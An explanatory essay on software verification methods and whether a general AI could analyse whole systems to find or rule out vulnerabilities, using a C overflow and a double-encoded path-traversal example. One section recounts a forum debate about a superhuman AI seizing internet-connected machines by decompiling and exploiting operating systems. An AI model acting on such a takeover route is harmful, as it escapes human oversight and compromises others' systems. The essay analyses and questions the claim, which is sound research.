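# System-wide causal analysis of software and networks by a general AI, compared with formal verification

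## How programs are checked for errors

Software verification is the branch of computer science that checks whether programs do what their makers want. Nearly all large programs contain errors, and some of those errors let an outsider take control of the machine. Programmers have therefore built tools that search for errors automatically, and others that prove a program free of a given kind of error. The proof tools work well on small programs but badly on very large ones. Some writers on AI risk think that a general AI (an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at or above the level of a skilled human) would not have this weakness, because it could work out how all the parts of a large system affect one another and so find flaws that no present tool can. Others reply that the tools are held back by limits on computation, which apply to an AI too.

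### States, runs and flaws

All the tools can treat a program as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A state consists of the contents of memory and the instruction about to execute, which, together with any input, determine the next state. A run is the resulting sequence of states. Dullien notes in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) that any real program fits this description because real computers have finite memory, though the number of states may be enormous.

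Dullien then compares the machine the developer intended with the machine the code actually produces. Many states of the real machine correspond to a state of the intended one, and others are harmless intermediate steps between two such states. He calls the rest "weird states". In these terms, a vulnerability is a reachable state that the owner did not intend and that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. An exploit is the input or sequence of actions that uses the vulnerability.

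Here is a small C function with such a flaw.

```c
 1  int put(unsigned key, unsigned pos, char c)
 2  {
 3      static char buf[16];
 4      if (pos > 16)
 5          return -1;
 6      if (key != 7041)
 7          pos = 0;
 8      buf[pos] = c;
 9      return buf[0];
10  }
```

The function stores one character in a table of 16 slots. Callers who supply the key 7041 may choose the slot, and everyone else writes to the first one. C numbers the slots from 0 to 15, so line 4 should reject position 16, but it doesn't. If a caller passes the key 7041 and the position 16, line 8 makes an out-of-bounds write, storing the character in the byte of memory after the table. Every other combination of key and position is harmless.

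The damage a stray byte does depends on what it overwrites. Dullien describes two versions of a tiny password server, one that stores its data in a plain array and one that uses linked lists (records that hold the addresses of other records). He assumes an attacker can flip a single bit of memory, once. The attacker can exploit the linked-list version this way, but Dullien proves that against the array version the attacker can do no better than guess passwords.

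### What a specification adds

To call a state unintended, one needs an account of what the owner intended. A specification gives that account precisely, by stating what a program must do or must never do. Some of its rules come from the programming language. For example, "No run writes outside `buf`" applies to any C program, and a tool can check it without input from the owner. Other rules, such as "A caller without the key can change only slot 0", can come only from the owner. If the programmer had typed 7014 on line 6 by mistake, the code would break no rule of C, and a tool that checks only memory errors would report no problem with the key.

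The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, gives an even smaller example, a three-line C function that returns `n + 1`. The C standard leaves the result undefined when `n` is already the largest number its type can hold. The developer may have known that this would never happen, or another part of the program may rely on how one particular compiler handles it. The code is the same either way, so reading it can't show which is true.

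Security rules can be stated just as exactly. For Dullien's password server, the rule is that an attacker who sends n messages must have at most an n/2³² chance of obtaining a stored secret, where 2³² is the number of possible passwords.

### Some runs and all runs

The obvious way to check a program against its specification is to run it and look at the result. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), an account of a career spent on both testing and proof, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's point that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), the manual of a tool for analysing C, gives the example of a function with two 32-bit inputs that runs in a billionth of a second. Trying every pair of inputs would take 600 years. `put` takes two such inputs and a character, so it has even more combinations to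 try. The manual adds that a test can pass even when it triggers a memory error, because the faulty program happens to behave correctly on that run.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the program meets its specification in every possible run. This doesn't require checking each run individually, just as proving a theorem about all triangles doesn't require measuring each one.

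An analysis is sound if it never declares a program free of a kind of error when the program contains such an error. A false alarm is a report of an error that does not exist. It is easy to achieve soundness alone by flagging every line, or to avoid false alarms alone by never reporting anything.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes or other faults. It takes in the compiled program, often some sample inputs, and a harness, a short piece of code that passes each input to the function under test. It returns the inputs that made the program fail. Most modern fuzzers use code coverage as a guide. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation, the fuzzer tracks which areas of the code each input reaches and generates variations on its stock of inputs to reach more.

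Writing one byte past the end of a table often has no visible effect, so programmers usually compile in a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop the program at the first illegal access. In *LibFuzzer From Scratch*, the blogger nyxfault shows the result for a 17-byte write into a 16-byte buffer. The report gives the kind of overflow, the size of the write and the source line, and the fuzzer saves the input that caused the overflow to a file. For `put`, the report would give a write of size 1 at line 8, and the saved input would contain 7041, 16 and some character.

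A fuzzer finds the flaw only if it tries a key and position that trigger it. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day in 2017 (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). At that rate, trying every pair of key and position would take about 5,000 years. Code coverage alone gives little guidance, because a key of 7040 reaches no more code than a key of 3. But many fuzzers also record the constants that a program compares its inputs with. Both 7041 and 16 appear in such comparisons, so one of these fuzzers would very likely find the flaw quickly.

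Recording comparisons does not expose every bug. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a function that divides by a number computed from its input and fails only when one field equals 4312. The fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without hitting the value. Recording comparisons would not have helped, because the program never compares the field with anything. The same article reports 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework for Linux desktops, after seven years of fuzzing that had reached about 19% of its code.

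A fuzzer can miss many errors. False alarms are rare because every report comes from an actual run, though a poorly written harness can cause them by passing a function inputs that the rest of the program never would. Google credits OSS-Fuzz with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program's text or compiled form without running it and returns a list of warnings with line numbers. The simplest tools match patterns. Flawfinder, for example, looks mainly for calls to C library functions considered risky, such as `strcpy`. It also flags fixed-size character arrays, so it would print a general warning about `buf` on line 3 even though `put` calls no functions. It would print the same warning after the programmer had corrected line 4. Other tools track how values move through the code, and may or may not connect line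 4 with line 8.

Abstract interpretation is the strict form. The analyser executes the program on sets of values instead of single values, and its approximations may add values to a set but never remove possible ones. On `put` it would start with `pos` anywhere from 0 to 4,294,967,295. After line 4 the range is 0 to 16. Line 7 contributes the value 0, which is already in the range, so at line 8 `pos` still lies between 0 and 16, while the table accepts only 0 to 15. Eva, which works this way, prints the condition it could not establish. In the manual's example, a loop that runs one step past a ten-slot array, that condition is `i < 10`. For `put` it would be `pos < 16`. If the programmer changes line 4 to reject 16, the range shrinks to 0 to 15 and the warning disappears, which amounts to a proof that `pos` stays within the table for all inputs. Bühler and colleagues explain that if the computed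 set contains every value that can occur, an analyser that warns whenever the set contains a bad value cannot miss a real error.

Rounding up can cause false alarms. Suppose the rest of the program sometimes passes the key 7041 and sometimes the position 16, but never both together. Line 8 is then safe as written. An analysis that keeps a separate range for each variable still warns about it, because the ranges do not record that the two values never occur together.

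Most widely used static analysers aren't sound, and they also raise false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) tested five free static analysers and 13 fuzzers on seven open-source programs into which a benchmark's makers had reinserted 112 real bugs. The static analysers produced some 44,000 reports. Automatic matching of reports to bugs credited them with 40 of the 112, but when two of the researchers read the 424 reports that fell in the affected functions, they could confirm only 12. The fuzzers, with ten 48-hour runs for each program, found 43 between them, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the benchmark has built-in detectors that act as a perfect sanitizer. Together, the tools found fewer than half of the bugs. One of the missed bugs appears only on 32-bit machines, and the fuzzers were running 64-bit builds.

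### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of specific input values. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the conditions the unknowns must meet for a run to take each one. An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once, then finds inputs that would reach a given point, if any exist. A symbolic execution tool takes the compiled program and a list of the inputs to treat as unknown, and returns one concrete test case for each path, including paths that end in an error.

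In `put`, one path leaves at line 5 and another passes through line 7. The third reaches line 8 with two constraints, `key = 7041` and `pos ≤ 16`. Before the write, the tool uses the solver to check whether `pos ≥ 16` is also possible. It is possible only when `pos = 16`, so the tool reports an invalid write with the test case 7041 and 16. The solver calculates these numbers, which a fuzzer might need luck to find. Imperial College London's *KLEE intro and demo* shows real output from the open-source tool KLEE for a function of similar size. The function has no branches, and only one of the four possible values of an index is outside the array. KLEE reports the out-of-bounds access after treating all four values together.

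If the tool finishes every path, it has covered every run of the code it analysed, but on larger programs it often doesn't finish. KLEE's *Tutorial One* warns that limits of time or memory may cut paths short, and errors further along those paths are missed. False alarms are uncommon when the tool starts from the program's real entry point. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) notes that they are more common when the tool analyses one function in isolation, as is often done to save time, because it then lacks the context that would rule some inputs out. For example, analysing only `put` doesn't show whether any caller ever passes 7041 with 16.

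### Model checking

A model checker takes a model and a property in logical notation, and searches all reachable states of the model for one that violates the property. A person may write the model by hand, or a tool may extract it from code. The checker either reports that the property holds throughout or returns a counterexample, a run that leads step by step to the violation. For `put`, the property would be "whenever line 8 is next, `pos` is below 16", and the counterexample would be a run that enters with key 7041 and position 16, passes the tests on lines 4 and 6, and arrives at line 8 with `pos` at 16.

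A checker that stored each state separately would be overwhelmed by the 2⁶⁴ pairs of key and position. Practical checkers represent whole sets of states as one formula, which makes the search trivial for a function like this. For larger systems they also discard detail, which again causes false alarms, for the same reason as in abstract interpretation. Some tools then use each spurious counterexample to restore just the detail that rules it out. Donaldson calls this cycle "great when it works", but it may never terminate.

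A full search of the model covers everything in it. Many checkers search only up to a bound, such as a fixed number of passes through each loop, and can miss whatever lies beyond it. `put` has no loops, so a bounded search of it is complete. Donaldson found bounded search useful in practice because the faults he and his colleagues found in the rules of two languages for graphics processors all showed up in quite small examples. He adds that other faults might appear only in larger examples.

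### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, takes a mathematical description of a program, a theorem about the program, and a proof written by a person or, more recently, an AI. A small trusted core of the software checks every step, and the proof assistant either accepts the proof or reports the step that failed.

For `put`, the theorem would be that for every key, position and character, the write at line 8 lands inside the table. If the key is wrong, `pos` is 0 and there is nothing more to prove. If the key is right, the assistant displays the remaining goal, which is to prove `pos < 16` given `pos ≤ 16`. No valid proof of that exists, so the assistant never accepts one, but it doesn't report a bug either. The author has to notice that 16 is the problem. Once line 4 rejects 16, the goal is to prove `pos < 16` from `pos ≤ 15`, which the assistant can do automatically.

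Verifiers such as Dafny fall between this and full automation. The programmer writes the specification and some hints into the code, and an SMT solver attempts the proof. On `put`, Dafny would report that it cannot prove the index is in range. It would report the same error for a correct program whose hints were too weak.

A proof assistant with a correct core will not accept a false theorem, but it will accept a true theorem that does not express what its author intended. If the author mistakenly wrote `pos ≤ 16` as the condition for a safe write, the faulty `put` would pass with a valid proof. Donaldson calls this the one mistake that a proof checker cannot catch.

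### The families compared

In the table, "all runs" means all runs of the program as the tool models it. The sizes are rough because the work a proof takes depends more on the number of states and the difficulty of the argument than on the number of lines. The proof-assistant figures come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose proof predates language models.

| Family | What a clean result guarantees | Human effort | Size usually handled |
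|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Nothing beyond the runs it tried | Writing harnesses, watching coverage, tracing crashes to their cause | Millions of lines (Donaldson); OSS-Fuzz covers over 1,300 projects (GitHub) |
| Static analysis, everyday tools | Nothing firm; 12 of 112 known bugs confirmed (Hassler and colleagues) | Little to set up, much to sort: about 44,000 reports on seven programs | Whole code bases, such as the 626,000 lines of OpenSSL (Hassler and colleagues) |
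| Static analysis, abstract interpretation | None of the checked kinds of error in all runs | Describing how outside code calls the program, tuning precision, examining alarms | Mostly embedded or similar code (Bühler and colleagues, on Eva) |
| Symbolic execution | No error of the checked kinds on the paths it finished | Marking the unknown inputs, setting limits of time and memory | Single functions and small programs in full; larger ones in part |
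| Model checking | The property holds in all runs, up to any bound set | Stating the property, often writing the model | Protocols and single components; states multiply with each added part |
| Proof assistants | The theorem holds for all runs | About 19 lines of proof for each line of C in seL4 | Around 10,000 lines; seL4 had 8,700 (Donaldson) |

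## The claim, and what global causal analysis would require

People disagreed about what an AI could find in software before any AI could audit code. *Questionnaire* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) polled experts and the public about progress towards intelligent machines and its likely effects. An early version of the dispute arose after someone posted a link to the poll on an internet forum about AI risk. The comments, most likely from the same summer, turned to a claim that a superhuman machine would be everywhere on the internet moments after someone connected it.

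A defender of the claim suggested that the AI would take over one computer, decompile its operating system (turn the machine code back into something like source code), look for flaws in the result and exploit them. A sceptic called this infeasible on existing hardware, and certainly impossible within moments. The sceptic said that solvers need large clusters and long runs even for small code bases or isolated parts of a library, and argued that if they could handle a whole operating system or network stack (the layers of software that send and receive network traffic), people would already be using them for that.

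Others answered that the AI needs only one exploit, and cited a study that found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They also pointed out that people don't run existing fuzzers and static analysers everywhere either, so the fact that nobody has done something is poor evidence that it can't be done. One commenter granted that an audit to catch every vulnerability would be extremely hard, but thought finding some was routine technical work.

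Part of the disagreement was only about speed. If the AI can do its analysis in advance, only the attack itself has to be quick, and the point about "moments" is much weaker. But analysing software in advance requires a copy of it. One sceptic asked how even someone with a billion years to think could find flaws in programs they didn't know existed. The reply was that an AI would probably already have much of the same software around it, or could get it from public repositories. That seems right for software like Linux, but not for a bank's in-house payment system.

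### The four premises

None of the commenters spoke of "global causal analysis". The term means working out which parts of a whole system, acting together, bring about a given behaviour, and what would change if one part were different. It is a fair name for what the more ambitious forms of the claim require of the AI. The argument then has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

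1. Many serious flaws arise from interactions between parts of a system.
2. Existing tools cannot follow those interactions across whole systems.
3. A general AI could follow them.
4. It could therefore break into systems that now resist attack, or secure them.

The premise about interactions is true of only some flaws. The flaw in the C function `put` is one wrong comparison, which a careful reader can see in that line. A bug in the network code of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, depends on three things together: a missing check on the start of a range, an integer overflow, and a branch that uses an unexpectedly null pointer. Noticing only one of these isn't enough to find the bug, but all three are in the same part of one program, so nobody has to understand the whole of OpenBSD to find it. The argument depends on flaws whose parts are much farther apart, and nobody in the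 2014 exchange estimated how common those are.

Existing tools struggle with whole systems for two different reasons, one of which is the amount of computation required. The security firm Rapid7 (2021) noted that checking whether a program can meet a certain condition leads to SAT, the standard example of a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. It compared security researchers who hope for help from AI to the two men in Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, who wait for someone who never comes. The 2014 sceptic also argued that the computation is too hard, and to the extent that this argument is right, it applies to an AI too.

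The other reason is missing information. Sean Heelan's *SMT Solvers for Software Security* (USENIX WOOT '12) discusses generating exploits from a formula that records how a program transforms its input. If the formula leaves out how the input affects the layout of memory, a solver cannot find an exploit that depends on that layout. Heelan concludes that no amount of computing power or improvement in solvers would help until someone models the problem properly.

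General intelligence doesn't remove a limit on computation, though the cases that matter may turn out to be easy ones. But building a good model of a system now depends on human experts, who read the code, the configuration and the manuals and decide what is relevant. A general AI could do most of that almost by definition. So the case that a general AI could do better than existing tools is strongest where the tools lack information that the AI could supply, and weakest where they have the right formula but can't solve it.

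Cho (2026), in *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?*, defends a similar premise from first principles. Cho models the target as a state machine that takes in strings and returns strings, and the hacker as a policy, a rule that takes the history of the exchange and returns the next input to send. Any finite exchange can be written as one string by joining the inputs and outputs with separators. Any policy that a computer could follow has a finite description, such as a program. Cho then argues that some language model, with suitable parameters, could approximate the policy.

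Even if every step is right, the argument gives the defenders little. It assumes a policy that already works and concludes that a model could imitate it, but it doesn't show that such a policy exists for a given target, that training would find the parameters, or that anyone could afford to run the resulting model. Cho says the paper mainly aims to describe what hacking is structurally, and it does better at that.

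### One flaw or every consequence

Cho's description makes it easy to distinguish a weak and a strong version of the claim. Both concern the set of all input sequences that drive a system from its starting state to a state the attacker wants. In the weak version, the AI can produce one member of this set. In the strong version, it knows the whole set, including whether the set is empty, and how the set would change if someone altered any part of the system.

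For `put`, the set contains 256 calls, all with key 7041 and position 16, one for each possible character. A fuzzer that finds one of them by chance satisfies the weak version. The strong version requires knowing that there are no others, and that making line 4 reject position 16 would leave the set empty.

Most of the 2014 exchange makes more sense given this distinction, and both sides could have been right. The sceptic denied that anything could analyse an entire operating system, which is close to denying the strong version. The replies defended the weak version, arguing that one exploit is enough and that tools already find some.

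The weak version of the claim doesn't require causal analysis, because an attacker can try inputs that have broken other systems and succeed without knowing why. So a long list of vulnerabilities found by an AI is not, by itself, evidence that the AI understands how each system works as a whole.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had language-model agents (large language models that work in a loop, reading files, running tools and acting on the results) audit code. Some agents mapped the architecture, others each looked for one class of attack, and further agents tried to disprove the findings. A single run found only about half of the bugs that turned up over several runs. An analyser that knew every consequence of the code would have found them all in the first run. A single run's share of all the bugs in the code may well be lower than half, since bugs that every run missed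 aren't counted.

Attackers and defenders also need different versions. The weak version is enough for an attacker who wants one way into one system, but not for one who wants to enter nearly any system on demand. That attacker needs a usable flaw in each target, though not all the flaws in any of them. A defender who wants to rule out attack needs the strong version for at least one specification, and formal verification tries to supply it by proving that the set of successful attacks is empty. Checking for the known kinds of attack is not enough. Few people knew of format-string attacks, in which a print command treats an attacker's text as formatting instructions, until they were publicised around 2000. Researchers then found the flaw in a great many programs that had been in use for years.

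### A failure between two programs

A small example shows what following an interaction involves. A web address can represent any character as a percent sign followed by a two-digit code. A full stop is `%2e`, and the percent sign itself is `%25`. In file paths, `..` means "go up one folder", so a web server that accepts it from strangers may expose private files.

Suppose a company puts a proxy, a program that screens requests and passes them on, in front of its file server.

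```text
proxy
 1  raw  = read_request()
 2  hits = hits + 1
 3  path = decode(raw)
 4  if ".." in path: reject()
 5  forward(path)

file server
 6  name = receive()
 7  file = decode(name)
 8  log(file)
 9  send(read("/srv/public" + file))
```

The proxy must never forward a path containing `..`. The file server must decode the path it receives and return the file at that location, starting from `/srv/public`. Both programs meet their specifications. The company also wants the system as a whole to prevent outsiders from reading any file outside `/srv/public`.

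| Point in the run | Plain attempt | Doubly encoded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1, as it arrives | `/%2e%2e/secret.txt` | `/%252e%252e/secret.txt` |
| Line 3, after one decoding | `/../secret.txt` | `/%2e%2e/secret.txt` |
| Line 4 | The proxy rejects it | The proxy lets it through |
| Line 7, after another decoding | | `/../secret.txt` |
| Line 9 | | The server sends `/srv/secret.txt` |

Both programs met their own specifications. The proxy team assumed that the server would use the same text the proxy had checked, and the server team assumed that somebody else had screened the path. Verifying each program separately would produce two correct proofs but miss the leak.

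### What could influence the result

One way to analyse such a system is to trace which statements can affect which others. A dependence graph has a node for each statement and two kinds of link. If one statement sets a variable and another may later use that value, a data dependence runs from the first to the second, as from line 3 to line 5. A control dependence runs from a test to the statements whose execution depends on its outcome, as from line 4 to line 5.

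Mark Weiser introduced program slicing around 1980. One picks a line and some variables, then deletes statements from the program, and what remains is the slice. On every input for which the original program finishes, the slice must also finish and give those variables the same sequence of values at that line. The whole program always qualifies as its own slice, so the aim is to find a small one, though no algorithm can find the smallest in every case. In practice, a slicer follows the links of the dependence graph backwards from the chosen line and keeps every statement it reaches.

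For the variable `file` at line 9, the slicer goes back to line 7, then line 6. If it has only the file server's code, it stops there. Line 5 is linked to line 6 because a configuration file gives the proxy the server's address, and neither program contains that link. Once someone adds it, the slice also includes lines 5, 4, 3 and 1, and leaves out only the hit counter and the log.

This is correct but not very helpful. The slice includes everything that could influence which file the server reads, and it would look much the same if the system were safe. For example, if the proxy decoded repeatedly until nothing changed, the same statements would still influence the same variable. A slice narrows down where to look, which may help a lot in a program of a million lines, but it doesn't distinguish harmful influences from harmless ones.

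The kernel study that came up in the 2014 exchange builds on dependence graphs. In it, Fabian Yamaguchi and colleagues merged the syntax of each statement in a program, the order in which statements can execute, and the dependences between them into what they called a code property graph. An analyst stores the graph in a database and writes queries that describe a type of flaw. One such query looks for a number that comes from a user's program and sets the size of a memory copy without being checked first. Queries like this led the researchers to the 18 vulnerabilities.

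That shows it is possible to run a useful analysis over a whole operating system kernel. But the queries mostly followed data within single functions, and the group only later extended the method to follow data between functions. The study is good evidence for the weak version of the claim and almost none for the strong one, because a tool can search every function in a kernel for a local pattern without working out how distant parts of the kernel affect each other.

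The proxy shows why joining up the graph isn't sufficient either. A query for "text from the network reaches `read` with no test for `..`" would raise an alarm when run on the file server alone, even if the proxy were perfect. With both programs in the graph, the query would find the test on line 4 and report nothing. To get the right answer, it has to account for line 7 changing the text after the test.

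### What did cause the failure

A different family of methods starts from a failure that has already happened. Andreas Zeller's delta debugging experiments on an input that makes the program fail. It cuts the input into pieces and runs the program without some of them. If a smaller input still causes the failure, it continues from that input. If none does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure go away. For an input of n elements, this takes at most n² + 3n tests, or 550 for the 22 characters of `/%252e%252e/secret.txt`.

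Deleting any single character from that request stops it from working, so it already satisfies the guarantee. But deleting the two characters `25` together from the first code gives a shorter request that also works. The proxy then checks `/.%2e/secret.txt`, which does not contain `..`, and lets it through. Whether delta debugging finds this shorter request depends on how it splits the text. The shorter request shows that disguising one of the two full stops is enough.

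The method also works on differences between versions of a program. In an early demonstration, Zeller used it on the debugger GDB, whose new release had 178,000 changed lines and no longer worked properly with DDD, a graphical front end. Delta debugging traced the failure to one change in the wording of a message; DDD depended on the old wording. Like the proxy's failure, this one arose between two programs, and the tool found the cause without any understanding of either.

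However, delta debugging can give different answers for the same system, depending on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose the proxy and server worked safely last month, and an upgrade then added the decoding on line 7. Delta debugging will point to line 7. If instead the proxy used to decode until nothing changed, and an upgrade made it decode only once, delta debugging will point to line 3.

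Both uses of delta debugging rest on the counterfactual test, under which one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. Applied to the leak, the test gives several causes. If the request had been encoded only once, the proxy would have rejected it. Without the decoding on line 7, the server would have looked for a folder literally named `%2e%2e` and found nothing. Deleting the check on line 4 would not have prevented the leak, but having it examine the fully decoded text would have. Whether the check counts as a cause therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with.

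The test has a better-known weakness, which is that it fails when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose the `read` function on line 9 also decodes its argument. This has no effect in the actual attack, because line 7 has already decoded everything. But if line 7 had not done so, `read` would have, and the file would still have leaked. By the simple test, the decoding on line 7 did not cause the leak, which is plainly wrong.

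Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. It describes a system by variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others, plus some values that come from outside. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables X having the values x is an actual cause of an outcome in a particular run if three conditions hold:

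- X had the values x in that run, and the outcome occurred.
- One can choose some other variables W, possibly none, and hold them at the values they actually had, so that giving X some different values prevents the outcome.
- No smaller part of X satisfies the condition above.

If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary counterfactual test. The freedom to hold other variables fixed is what solves the problem with `read`. Let D be 1 if line 7 decodes the path, and let B be 1 if `read` finds something left to decode. Given the attacker's request and the proxy as it is, the equations are

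B = 1 − D  
leak = 1 if D = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise 0.

In the actual run, D is 1 and B is 0. Setting D to 0 makes B equal to 1, so the leak still occurs. But setting D to 0 while holding B at its actual value of 0 prevents the leak. The decoding on line 7 is therefore an actual cause, as common sense suggests. The third condition excludes irrelevant things, such as the hit counter, from the cause.

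A programmer who correctly identifies line 7 as the cause and deletes it will find that the leak is still there. What caused a failure can differ from what would prevent the next one, and global causal analysis has to identify both. Here it should report that line 7 caused the leak and that changing line 7 alone would not fix it.

Halpern and Pearl's definition takes the equations as given, but for a real system, writing them is most of the work. With software, unlike in history or medicine, an investigator who has a full copy of the system can find out what would have happened without writing any equations, by restoring its exact state, changing one thing and running it again. This is much harder with a live network that includes other people's machines.

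### Finding the failure before it happens

Delta debugging and the tests for causation both need a failure to explain. Someone looking for an unknown vulnerability doesn't have one, and has to work out from the system itself that one is possible. In the proxy example, they would have to learn from the configuration that the two programs are connected, notice that both decode, and state the rule about `/srv/public`, which appears in neither program's specification. The remaining step is to find a request that contains `..` after two decodings but not after one. A solver that handles text could probably do that in seconds, and many security testers would try `%252e` out of habit.

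So this flaw is hard to find mainly because of Heelan's problem. Once somebody has written down the right question, the computation is trivial. How much a general AI would improve on present tools depends largely on how many real flaws are like this one, and how many are still hard to find even with the right question written down.

Ruling out every such failure is a larger task even here. Suppose the company changes the proxy to decode the path until it stops changing, and then check for `..`. The decoding on line 7 and any decoding inside `read` now have no effect, and one can prove in a few lines that no path with `..` reaches the disk. The proof assumes that no shortcut inside `/srv/public` points to a folder outside it, and that nothing else alters the path along the way. If the company later installs a cache between the proxy and the server, and the cache converts unusual characters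 to their plain equivalents, a single character that looks like two small dots will pass the proxy's check and reach the server as `..`.

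## Limits that bind every analyser

No tool can correctly determine, for every possible combination of proxy, cache and file server programs, whether a path containing `..` can reach the disk. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, and it applies to any analyser that runs on a computer, however intelligent.

### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is whether a program can send a file from outside `/srv/public`. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an `if`, which any editor can check.

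The proof rests on an earlier result of Alan Turing's, that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts or runs for ever. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard argument. Applied to the leak, it begins by supposing that somebody has a perfect leak detector. Take any program A and any input w, and write this program:

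```text
T
 1  run A on w in a sealed simulation
 2  send("/srv/secret.txt")
```

If A halts on w, T leaks the file. If A never halts, T never gets to line 2. The detector's verdict on T therefore also settles whether A halts, and since A and w could be anything, the detector would solve Turing's problem. So there is no perfect detector. The argument works just as well with other behaviours on line 2. (If a program that runs for ever and does nothing already has the property in question, line 2 needs a behaviour that lacks it, and the two verdicts swap.)

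These limits don't depend on how the analyser works, so they also apply to a general AI. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that runs the AI on the program's own text. If the AI answers that the program has a given property, the program then behaves so that it lacks the property; otherwise, it behaves so that it has it. An AI that never makes a false claim therefore can't claim that this program has the property, even though it does. Randomness doesn't remove the limit either. For any suitably calibrated AI that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but about which the AI always declines to answer.

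These programs are strange because each one contains the AI that fails to analyse it. A different AI might well get it right. But ordinary-looking code can be hard to analyse too. A program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and write outside a table if it finds one. On a machine with unlimited memory, proving this program safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

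The theorem rules out a single procedure that answers correctly for every program. It allows an analyser that sometimes answers "don't know", is occasionally wrong, or happens to be right about all the programs people actually write. One can also refuse to run programs that are hard to check. Type checkers do this when they reject a program they can't show to be safe, even if it would have run without errors.

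Results on the halting problem give some idea of how much room these limits leave. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a competition for verification tools, asking whether each program halts on all inputs. A correct "yes" scored 2 points, "don't know" scored 0, and a wrong "yes" lost 32. Each model answered ten times per program, and any disagreement among its answers counted as "don't know". This happened on 3% of the programs for GPT-5 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scored this way, both of these 2025 models would have beaten every tool in the competition except the winner.

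The models did much worse at proof. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run for ever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. Scores also fell as the programs got longer, and half of the programs were under about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), so the result is a poor guide to how the models would do on an operating system. Newer models would probably score higher, but the theorem means that every model will fail on some programs.

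### How fast the cases multiply

Turing and Rice proved their results for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could settle any such question by following every run until it stops or repeats a state. But ten 32-bit variables alone can take 2³²⁰ combinations of values, about 2 × 10⁹⁶.

Checking every path instead of every state is no easier. A program with 60 independent `if` statements in a row has about 10¹⁸ paths, and checking them all at a million a second would take about 36,500 years. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, make this harder because the outcome can depend on which thread runs next. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and with a third such thread the number is more than 5.5 trillion. This may help explain why GPT-5's mistakes in the halting test were concentrated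 in programs with several threads, while it made almost none on simple loops and recursion.

Nobody can list this many cases, but a cleverer method might not need to, so complexity theorists study how much time the best possible method would take on the worst possible program. The standard problem is reachability, or whether any run can arrive at a given state. *Analysis of Boolean Programs* covers programs whose variables can only be true or false and whose functions may call themselves. Reachability for these programs is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time for any method grows faster than any fixed power of the program's length. Theorists have proved this, whereas many similar claims about hard problems are still conjectures.

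If no function ever calls itself, even indirectly, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete. A moderate amount of memory is then enough to solve it, but no known method is always fast, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Malkis (2024) gives the same class for finite-state programs with several threads in *Reachability in Parallel Programs Is Polynomial in the Number of Threads*. Without variables, the problem is easy, even with recursion. Variables, more than function calls, seem to make programs hard to analyse.

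The worst case can also overstate the difficulty of analysing a system that has some regularity. Suppose 20 threads all run the same ten-step program. There are 10²⁰ arrangements if an analyser tracks which thread is at which step. But the threads are interchangeable, so it only needs to count how many are at each step, which leaves about 10 million arrangements (before counting any variables they share).

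### How tools reach large programs

Abstraction, which let one range stand for every value of `pos` in `put`, is the oldest way to avoid listing cases. Ranges like that one raise a false alarm on this piece of C:

```c
 1  int x;
 2  if (reverse)
 3      x = -1;
 4  else
 5      x = 1;
 6  speed = 100 / x;
```

A program might set `x` to −1 on one branch and 1 on the other, then divide by `x` after the branches join. An analyser that keeps one interval for each variable combines the two values into the smallest interval that covers both, which runs from −1 to 1. This interval includes 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that can't happen.

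Which abstraction works better depends on the program, and a cruder one works better here. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund, 2023) illustrates the technique with an abstraction that records only whether a number is zero. On both branches `x` is non-zero, so line 6 is safe. But if line 6 divided by `x + 2`, this abstraction would raise a false alarm, because the sum of two non-zero numbers may be zero. The interval for `x + 2` runs from 1 to 3, which proves the division safe.

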